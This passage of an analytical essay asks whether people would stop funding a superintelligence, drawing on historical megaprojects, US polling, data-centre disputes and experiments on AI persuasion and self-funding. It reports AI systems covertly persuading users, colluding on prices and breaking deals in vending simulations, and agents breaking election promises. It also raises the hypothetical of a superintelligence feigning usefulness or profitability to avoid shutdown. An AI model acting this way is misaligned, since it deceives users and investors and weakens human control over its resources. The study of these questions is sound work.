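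Congress had to decide whether to spend the roughly $9 billion still needed to finish the collider, and cancelling it would not recover the $2 billion already spent. After four years of spending, the remaining cost was higher than the 1989 estimate for the whole project.

AIP lists other reasons, including the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping, a lack of foreign money and a large class of new members who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 new members who voted, 81 opposed the collider, though it would have lost even without their votes. Riordan found memos from early 1993 in which White House officials advised President Clinton not to ask Japan for $1 billion. They worried that Japan would think the collider mattered more to him than aid to Russia. Riordan thinks the money might have saved the project.

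Very few opponents attacked the science. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped to lead the campaign against the collider, called it "good science" that the country could not afford. The collider served no everyday want, but that was already true in 1989, when 78% of voting members supported it. By the time Congress refused to keep paying, the price and the state of the budget had changed and the Cold War had ended. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that people would stop paying for a superintelligence that does not serve their basic wants.

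### ITER

ITER, a fusion reactor in the south of France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of heat from hydrogen fuel while using 50 megawatts to heat the fuel. It will not generate electricity. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed up in 2007 to be members for 35 years.

The first plan for the ITER reactor was to finish construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Under the present schedule, in the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), research starts in 2034 and the reactor reaches full magnetic energy in 2036. It won't run on deuterium-tritium, the fuel meant to deliver the promised power, until 2039. The organisation blames the delay on the pandemic, faulty parts and overly optimistic planning.

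The total cost is harder to establish because the members deliver most of the parts themselves instead of paying cash. In 2001 the estimate for all of construction was about €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion (Research Professional News (2017)). Fusion for Energy manages Europe's contribution, and its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) puts Europe's part of construction at €23.3 billion in 2025 prices. Yet the Congressional Research Service estimates only about $20 billion for the entire project.

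Europe has paid about €12 billion of its €23.3 billion bill and has €11.4 billion still to pay. Even after adjusting for inflation, the remaining amount is more than twice what Europe first expected to pay for the whole project. Congress cancelled the collider when it was in a similar position, but Europe's project has continued, so a growing bill can't be enough on its own to end a project.

ITER's funders have reduced or delayed their payments but have kept funding it. The EU cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2023 to 2025 by about €1.05 billion, and France paid €60 million of the €126.6 million it owed for 2024, deferring the rest. The European Court of Auditors notes that the new plan would keep ITER running until 2059, 17 years after the current agreement ends, and that members might refuse to extend the agreement. The auditors also worry that other fusion projects could make ITER irrelevant.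 At least 45 private companies are working on fusion, and in 2022 a US laser facility got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put into the fuel.

Work on ITER continues for now. Its members restated their support in June 2026 (ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026)). In July, engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

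### Two earlier disappointments in AI

AI has lost its funding before. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics, to review the field. Some of the scientists who wrote to him expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. In his 1973 report, Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He harshly criticized the work meant to connect the two, mainly general-purpose robots, and thought no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised.

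His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by trying out possibilities can solve a toy problem, but the possibilities multiply with every step. With ten choices at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans.

The council withdrew much of its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities. Lighthill wasn't solely responsible, since members of the largest group, at Edinburgh, were also quarrelling with each other, but his report gave the council a respectable reason to withdraw support.

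Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, aiming to build computers within ten years that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They built special computers with hundreds of processors to do this quickly.

The computers worked, but by 1992, after about $400 million in spending, they could not hold a conversation or do much else that a business would pay for. Ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialized ones. The ministry offered the software free to anyone and moved on to a new research programme, Real World Computing, which relied much less on logic programming.

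Of the six projects, this one came closest to ending for lack of customers, but the ministry still paid for the full ten years. Both AI programmes ended because the machines fell far short of what their builders had promised, not because nobody wanted intelligent machines. If the machines had understood speech in 1992, Japan would probably have found plenty of buyers.

### What kept the money coming

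Rivalry is the obvious explanation for Apollo's funding. *Chariots for Apollo*, another history of the programme, says that by 1966 Apollo had lost much of its emotional support, partly because many Americans believed they had already won the race. Rivalry also revived British AI. In 1983 the government launched a £350 million computing programme, largely because Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project.

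The super collider also had a rival. The Reagan administration wanted it to overtake European physics, and Riordan argues that this made it larger than it needed to be and harder to share with other countries. LIGO was finished without any comparable race. A rival seems to increase funding only when people are afraid of losing, and few voters were afraid of losing to a particle laboratory in Geneva. AI companies do fear losing to one another, and their race has no clear end point like the Moon landing.

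LIGO and the Fifth Generation each had a single committed patron, which seems like an advantage, but a project can also last with many backers. ITER has seven members and has survived several disputes among them. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back a few years later, and Russia is still a member despite European sanctions (Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026)). The super collider, by contrast, depended almost entirely on one government, which withdrew its support.

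A long project's survival probably depends more on how easily its patrons can leave than on how many it has. Supporters of the Texas collider had to win a new vote in Congress every year. CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, has a council of member states that settles problems largely by consensus. The collider's estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, but more than 20 countries kept paying. An AI laboratory with years of non-cancellable computing contracts is in some ways closer to CERN than to the Texas collider, although a contract holds only if the company that signed it can honor it.

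Partial results help a project keep its funding less than one might expect. NASA's early flights went so well that they persuaded people the race was over, which made it harder to win support for the rest of the programme. Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together, but this did not impress Lighthill. LIGO's first detectors discovered nothing, yet the NSF paid for better ones. LIGO's engineers could show that the detectors were becoming more sensitive, and physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect a signal at some level of sensitivity. Progress seems to reassure funders when they can see how much further there is to go, and nobody could have told Lighthill how far Freddy was from a thinking machine.

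AIP's *LIGO* (1999) describes the project as the largest single enterprise the NSF had ever undertaken, and some astronomers fought it in Congress because they feared for their own grants, so low cost probably does not explain its survival. British AI research cost less than LIGO and lost its funding anyway. Apollo cost too much for anyone to overlook.

Medium-sized projects may be the most at risk of being cut. In June 1993, the House voted against the super collider and, in the same week, spared the International Space Station's predecessor by a single vote. The station project had many of the same problems as the collider, but according to AIP it supported far more jobs, spread over far more of the country. A spokesman for the collider complained that his project was big enough to be noticed but not big enough for its jobs to save it.

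Support for the space station complicates the premise that resources follow human wants. A politician could vote for the station without caring about space, because voters in the district wanted wages. Those wages paid for food and rent, so in a sense the station served the basic wants of the people building it. A superintelligence project could win support in the same way during construction, whatever the finished system did.

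### Sixteen combinations and six cases

Six projects are too few to show which of the four explanations matters most, since each explanation can be true or false of a project, which makes sixteen possible combinations. The six are also famous because of how they ended. A fair sample would include proposals that never got their first grant, such as the smaller collider that Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, suggested in 1983. Riordan thinks a project of that kind would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson years earlier.

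All six projects ran mainly on public money, so they are weak evidence of how long private investors will wait. Taxpayers had to fund Apollo even if they disliked it, but investors can sell their shares in an AI company they dislike.

None of the projects could earn much before it was finished, either. The eleven miles of tunnel dug for the collider in Texas were no use to anyone without the rest of the machine. An AI company halfway to superintelligence already has models that customers pay for, and it can use the income to continue. This makes AI harder to cut off than a collider, but it also gives customers influence they never had over the Moon landings.

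None of the machines could influence its own budget. The super collider's supporters had to argue for it in Congress, and they lost. A sufficiently capable AI system might argue for its own funding or earn the money itself.

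## Surveys and local politics: can public opposition cut off the supply?

Most Americans thought Apollo was poor value, but few cared enough to stop it. AI is also unpopular, but its opponents can obstruct it in a way Apollo's critics could not. Data centres need land, electricity and often a lot of water, which local officials can sometimes refuse to provide.

### What Americans say about AI

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. This view was already common in February, when 63% gave a similar answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

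Poll results can depend heavily on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that worded their questions differently. All five used random samples and found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew survey from June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one.

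The most alarming result comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked in September 2026: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival and still think it very unlikely, which qualifies Roser's conclusion that most Americans believe there is such a risk. The same poll found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

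### Should anyone build a superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, explained the term "superhuman AI" to poll respondents before asking about it. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans say nobody should ever develop it. The proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it.

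*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that in June 2026 voters in both parties said companies should build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. In September the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would pause AI development until there were guardrails and would ban superintelligence completely, so a voter who supported only the pause might still have agreed.

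Pollsters with no stake in the answers get results similar to those of campaign groups, which do have one. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14% put innovation first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

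Most of these people would accept a superintelligence, or at least tolerate one, if somebody showed that it was safe. That is different from refusing to pay for a machine because it does nothing for them, and none of these polls covers such a machine.

### Why people use what they distrust

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users worldwide. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%.

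Users and critics of AI are partly different people, but if 62% of adults use AI at least occasionally and 64% think it is developing too fast, at least 26% must be both. The overlap is probably larger, because use has grown since November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots every day, although more adults expected AI to harm them and society than to help.

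This is consistent, because a person who gives up ChatGPT loses its help with letters and homework without slowing AI development. The same person might gladly vote for a law that slowed every company down. Similarly, drivers who support a lower speed limit don't usually drive at that speed while everyone else overtakes them. The firms in the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model face much the same problem.

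People may also like the current product and fear a later one. Someone can value a chatbot's advice on a rash and still not want its maker to build a system that outthinks every doctor, even though their subscription helps fund that system.

Another reason is that few people treat AI as an urgent political issue. The Argument magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly, so only about 2 in 27 (7%) of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

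Perhaps many of them don't really believe the answer they gave, or they believe it but can't see what a vote would change. Either way, concern on this scale has little effect on an AI company's income unless it changes what people buy or how they vote.

American opinion is also unusual. Gallup polled people in 37 countries and found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People who used AI more often generally trusted it more, though Gallup could not tell which caused the other.

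Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and people often felt both. On average, 49% thought the potential benefits of AI outweighed its environmental costs and 39% disagreed. If American opposition became strong enough to stop construction, a company could look for sites in countries where people are more excited about AI.

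### Five dollars a month

People have firmer opinions about a data centre near their home. In March 2026, 65% of 1,397 US adults told Quinnipiac they opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) lists their reasons, including electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

A Politico poll found much less opposition. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. The other 35% took neither side, which may explain much of the difference between the polls. Support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

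Data centres have raised electricity bills in some places. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Divided equally among the people PJM serves, this would be roughly $12 a month each, though businesses pay part of it. Where there is spare capacity, a large new customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, as utilities sometimes argue. This is much less likely where the utility has to build new power plants.

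### Blocked, delayed and moved

By March 2025, local opponents had helped block $18 billion of data center projects in the United States and delay another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition. Over the next three months, it counted 20 more proposals, worth $98 billion, blocked or delayed in 11 states. These were about two thirds of the projects it was following, so roughly ten contested projects went ahead without a recorded setback.

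These large sums overstate what AI companies lost, because much of the $98 billion was only delayed. The $98 billion is also only about 11% of the $856 billion that OpenAI alone now plans to spend on compute. In the $1 trillion example, waiting eleven years instead of ten would raise the prize an investor needs from $21.6 trillion to $23.3 trillion. Most investors willing to make the original bet would probably still make it.

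A cancelled project may also reappear elsewhere. Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, but said it would look for another site in the region. It was already building a huge complex in nearby Mount Pleasant.

Moratoria can block data centres across a whole city or state. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, after residents fought a proposal near the city's wells. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide pauses in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one that April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. The town wanted the project's jobs and tax revenue, much as some congressional districts had wanted the space station's jobs.

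A national moratorium would be far more serious than any of these, because a company could not escape it by moving to the next county, though it could still move to another country.

### A data centre outside Tucson

Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre planned for the desert southeast of Tucson, Arizona, shows how much local opponents can do. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted 290 acres of county land, and in June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 to sell and rezone it.

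Beale then needed Tucson to annex the site, because the city would supply water for cooling. Residents filled public meetings to object. They pointed out that Tucson is in a desert with a long drought, and they feared that the project's demand for electricity would raise their bills. County officials had signed a confidentiality agreement, so they could not tell residents which company would use the data centre. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline for recycled water and promised jobs and tax revenue. On 6 August the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

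The developer could still proceed without the city's permission because the land remained in the county. The following month Beale returned with a design that would cool the computers mainly with air and use far less water. In December, state regulators approved an agreement for Tucson Electric Power to supply the first phase.

By the end of 2025, the opponents had changed the project but had not stopped it. They saved a large amount of water but probably increased electricity use, since air cooling usually needs more power. In a sense they redirected the building, but not the AI, because the city council had no say in what the computers would run.

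### Elections and bills

Voters can also change who regulates utilities and who writes the laws. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two Republican members of the state's utility commission with Democrats, after a campaign about rising electricity bills in which data centres were a prominent issue.

A year later, AI was a national campaign issue. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That would be expected if only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues.

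The election may still affect AI companies. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour safety rules did well, and it considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

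Any such law would need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Fear of a rival also led the United States to fund Apollo. Voters don't seem to share this fear strongly, since fewer than half said that competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, while about eight in ten said so of keeping AI under human control.

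The laws people favour might not cut off the supply. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A company that met the standards could carry on, and might find it easier to raise money from investors who had worried about a ban.

### When a developer holds back

A developer can also withhold resources from its own system. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model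 for research on making AI more capable.

The training delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Each day of postponement takes about two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, so the exact number deserves little confidence, but the error would have to be very large for the postponement to matter to funding.

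The pause does not fit the blocking prediction well, because Anthropic had plenty of money, its customers had not left, and Amodei's reasons were about safety. But the pause shows that a company can slow down without first going bankrupt, which matters if voters or governments want several companies to slow down together.

### Gans's argument

The economist Joshua Gans expects people to keep AI supplied because it is too valuable to them to give up. At a conference on transformative AI, another economist, Chad Jones, argued that society should be willing to spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction. His reasoning would justify spending about 5% of GDP. Gans replied that the only known method is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that nobody is doing this because AI's "economic value is too high".

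He then applies the same point to a superintelligence that might kill people to protect itself. It would have a reason to do so only if people threatened its existence, and people would not threaten something so useful. On this view, the danger begins when the system "is no longer economically valuable to us".

Gans does not support the claim that nobody would fund a superintelligence, but he leaves part of it open. People might turn against a system that had stopped being useful. But a superintelligence would have a reason to stay useful as long as people could shut it down, and to look profitable while it needed investors.

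A system can be very valuable in total while most of the value goes to its owners and business customers, and much of the harm falls on other people. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. If that happens, freight will become cheaper, but he may lose his job. He therefore has good reason to oppose the technology, even though it raises national income.

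Some of these losses would be cheap to repair. Suppose a data centre the size of Project Blue raised bills by $5 a month for 450,000 customers, roughly the number that Tucson Electric Power serves. That would cost them $27 million a year, less than 1% of the project's construction cost. The developer could reimburse them without much difficulty, which would probably win back some of the support that the Politico poll found was lost at $5. Compensating people for lost careers would cost much more, and no payment could compensate them for extinction. So the objections that have obstructed the most data centres so far may also be the easiest to resolve with money.

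Gans is therefore probably right that high economic value makes a general slowdown difficult. But people who gain little can still vote, and there can be enough of them to stop a project in their own town. Whether they could stop AI development nationally depends on how many of them care about it more than any other issue on the ballot.

### Unmet wants, or threatened ones?

Opponents talk about electricity, water, jobs and control, and rarely complain that AI does nothing for them. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as popular a priority as keeping AI under human control. In the Politico poll, 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

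Base desires do motivate this resistance, as a defender of the claim could point out, since people want to keep their homes warm, earn a living and not be killed. But the claim predicts that people will withhold resources from a system because it fails to satisfy their wants, whereas these people object because it threatens things they already have. A system can do one without the other. An AI that cured cancer could still raise the neighbours' bills, and one that only counted prime numbers on a remote island would meet little opposition even though it did nothing to satisfy people's basic wants.

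The best evidence that public opposition could cut off the supply is Quinnipiac's finding that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expect more good than harm. If those 53% stopped buying AI and voted against anyone who supported it, the companies would be in serious trouble, but so far many of these people seem to use it anyway. Opponents did win a vote in Tucson, but they were fighting over water and power before anyone would officially tell them whose computers these were, so whose wants the computers would serve can hardly have mattered to them.

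## Experiments and case reports: can an AI system raise or earn its own resources?

Tucson's council could refuse Project Blue because the developer needed the city's water. The claim about superintelligence assumes that people will likewise always have something the system needs and be free to withhold it. They would be less free if the system could persuade them to provide it, and their choice would matter less if the system could earn its own money. Either way, money would make the system independent only if the system, rather than a company or person, decided how to spend it.

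### A pound for Save the Children

The last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus, had a typed conversation, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to the charity. Some talked to a canvasser and some to Claude, usually for about ten minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral subject with an AI. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

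On average, people gave 6.6p more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to Claude. The canvassers' 1,019 conversations therefore raised about £67 extra, and Claude's 1,528 raised about £325. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or roughly £23 for a ten-minute conversation, so the experiment cost far more than it raised, but it wasn't intended to raise money.

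The money was also a windfall that participants had just received, and they had volunteered to talk. When the researchers offered them another pound about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave. But a fading effect matters less for money than for opinions, because donors who lose interest don't get their money back, and an investor who was only briefly convinced might be committed for years.

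Investors, though, take longer than ten minutes to decide, and they examine the accounts first. At 21.3p a conversation, a system would need more than 20 billion conversations to raise as much as SSI has, so it would do much better to approach a few rich people. No experiment in this section tests whether that would work. Claude was also asking on behalf of children, so we don't know whether people would give as much towards its own chips.

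The team's earlier experiments, on British political issues, suggest that the advantage comes from making many claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the speed and message length of a human debater, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than champion debaters who had practised with a coaching tool. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied. This is worrying if a system has a reason to look more profitable than it is, although an investor can hire someone to check its claims.

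### Eight weeks of hints

An AI that people use every day might influence them more gradually. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

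The hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hints did have a small effect, about a tenth as large as the conversation's.

One reason is that people rarely talked about anything relevant. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never came across its argument. Those who did come across it moved only slightly more than average, perhaps because a typical hint was 54 words long, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation.

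Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, so a company that tried this would risk losing subscribers.

Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier than usual by choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. They also made it harder by telling the chatbot to be discreet and not training it to persuade. A determined company might do better, but it would also be easier to catch.

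This evidence about public opinion does little to weaken the claim. A shift of one point could decide a vote as close as the one that saved the space station, but it would not make a public that thinks AI is moving too fast want to pay for more of it. Users' attachment may help a system more than argument does, since some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o mainly because they enjoyed its companionship.

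### Truth Terminal

The best-known gift to a chatbot went to Truth Terminal, a bot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, connected to the social network X in 2024. It posted crude jokes, mock prophecies and requests for money. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also backs SSI, sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant with no conditions, knowing it was a bot. At list prices, that would pay for about three weeks of AI use by the median OpenAI researcher in 2026.

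In October 2024, an unknown person created a crypto token named Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) after one of the bot's running jokes. The bot promoted it on X. Within weeks, all the GOAT tokens together were worth more than $1 billion on paper, and the tokens people had sent to the bot's wallet were worth more than $1 million. By the spring of 2025, GOAT's price had fallen by more than 90%.

The billion dollars was the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens, not money the bot could spend. Other people owned nearly all the tokens, and anyone who tried to sell a large part of them would have pushed the price down. Ayrey also approved the bot's posts and controlled its wallet, so it is more accurate to say that he and the bot raised money together.

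Only Andreessen's grant was clearly a gift. People bought GOAT because they hoped to get rich or wanted to be in on the joke, which are ordinary wants. The case fits the premise that people give resources to what serves their wants, but it also shows how little a system may have to offer. The bot provided no useful service and had no plan for making its buyers a profit. They bought because they expected others to buy after them. Investors in AI companies often expect the same, although those companies have more to sell.

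We can learn very little from a single success about how likely such attempts are to succeed. Many people have since connected chatbots to crypto wallets, and we mostly hear about the ones that make money.

### Fridges, shops and a café

AI systems already earn large sums by being useful, but people at the companies that own them rent the computers, make the contracts and collect the money. Several experiments test whether a model could run a business itself.

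*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI models $500 and a vending machine to run in a simulation. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay $2 a day to operate the machine. Its score was its cash plus the value of its unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the testing company Andon Labs, designed the test partly to measure whether AI can acquire capital, because AI would need capital in many of the scenarios where it becomes dangerous.

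The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model lost money in its worst run. It tried to stock goods before they arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 charges continued. The score also left out the cost of running the model, which an independent business would have to pay.

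Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) ran the test with a real fridge in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model's only reply was that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

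Newer models with better tools had almost eliminated the loss-making weeks by December, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), and the business had opened in New York and London. Making the model follow procedures, such as looking up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price, helped a great deal. Giving it an AI chief executive helped much less. The executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and the two models sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

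People still had to deliver the goods and step in when customers got the shop into trouble. The model also needed a human to make purchases, because Anthropic had deliberately given it no way to pay. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions another trial, in which reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked their machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

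Scores in simulations have kept rising. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the latest test, at $11,182. In that test, three competing models could email one another and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

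AI agents could still do much better. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the harder version, though competition would lower that. In *AutoVend* (2026), AI agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four out of five did worse than a simple program with fixed stock-control rules.

AI-run shops have done worse in the real world than in simulations. Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after people reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. A month later, the store was losing money fast. A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona was also unprofitable in November 2026. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still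 can’t turn a profit*, reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

There are no matching human-run shops to compare these with, and many people also lose money running cafés. Running a shop is also an odd test for a superintelligence, because a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably earn more by selling research or software than by selling coffee. The failures matter mainly because some of them would recur in any business. A system that forgets its own rules, or gives in when a customer insists, would also lose money selling software.

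Despite its losses, the San Francisco store also didn't close immediately, because its owner learns from it. Even an AI business that loses money can get funding from people who find it interesting, at least while the sums are small.

### Working for energy

When an AI-run shop runs out of money, it closes, but the model that ran it keeps running elsewhere. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested what AI agents do when they must stop once they run out of energy. They built 24 small worlds, each with six agents and a limit of 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called the underlying model. Agents could earn more by solving computer-security puzzles, but each world offered only three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

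The agents could send messages, transfer energy and hold elections, but Zhang and Shang gave them no economic strategy. In the twelve main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, some of them loans. Thirty of the transfers kept alive an agent that could not otherwise have met the next day's charge. In worlds where the elected leader handed out the puzzles, candidates made promises. One offered another agent a puzzle in return for support, won, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

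It would be easy to conclude that the agents wanted to survive and invented an economy to do so. To see how much came from the set-up, the researchers changed one part at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No puzzles to earn energy from | No transfers in the one world they tried |
| Energy still displayed but no longer needed | Transfers fell from 41 to 1 |
| No instruction to survive | Transfers that kept others going hardly changed |
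| Leader elected but puzzles assigned at random | Energy spread more equally, no promises of puzzles |

So the transfers depended much more on the rules about energy than on the wording of the instructions. But the researchers wrote those rules and supplied the elections and a way to transfer energy, and the models had learned from human writing what a loan or a campaign promise is. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to scarcity without being told how, but much weaker evidence that they would create these institutions without such rules and mechanisms already in place.

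The agents also earned little. In the twelve main worlds, they started with a total of 2,736 units of energy and earned 944 more, so about three quarters of their energy was given to them at the start. On average they lasted 11 of the 25 days. Even the energy they earned came from the researchers, who had chosen to reward them for solving puzzles that nobody needed solved. These agents could only share out what people had given them, whereas a closed machine economy would have to produce its own inputs.

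### Bitcoin

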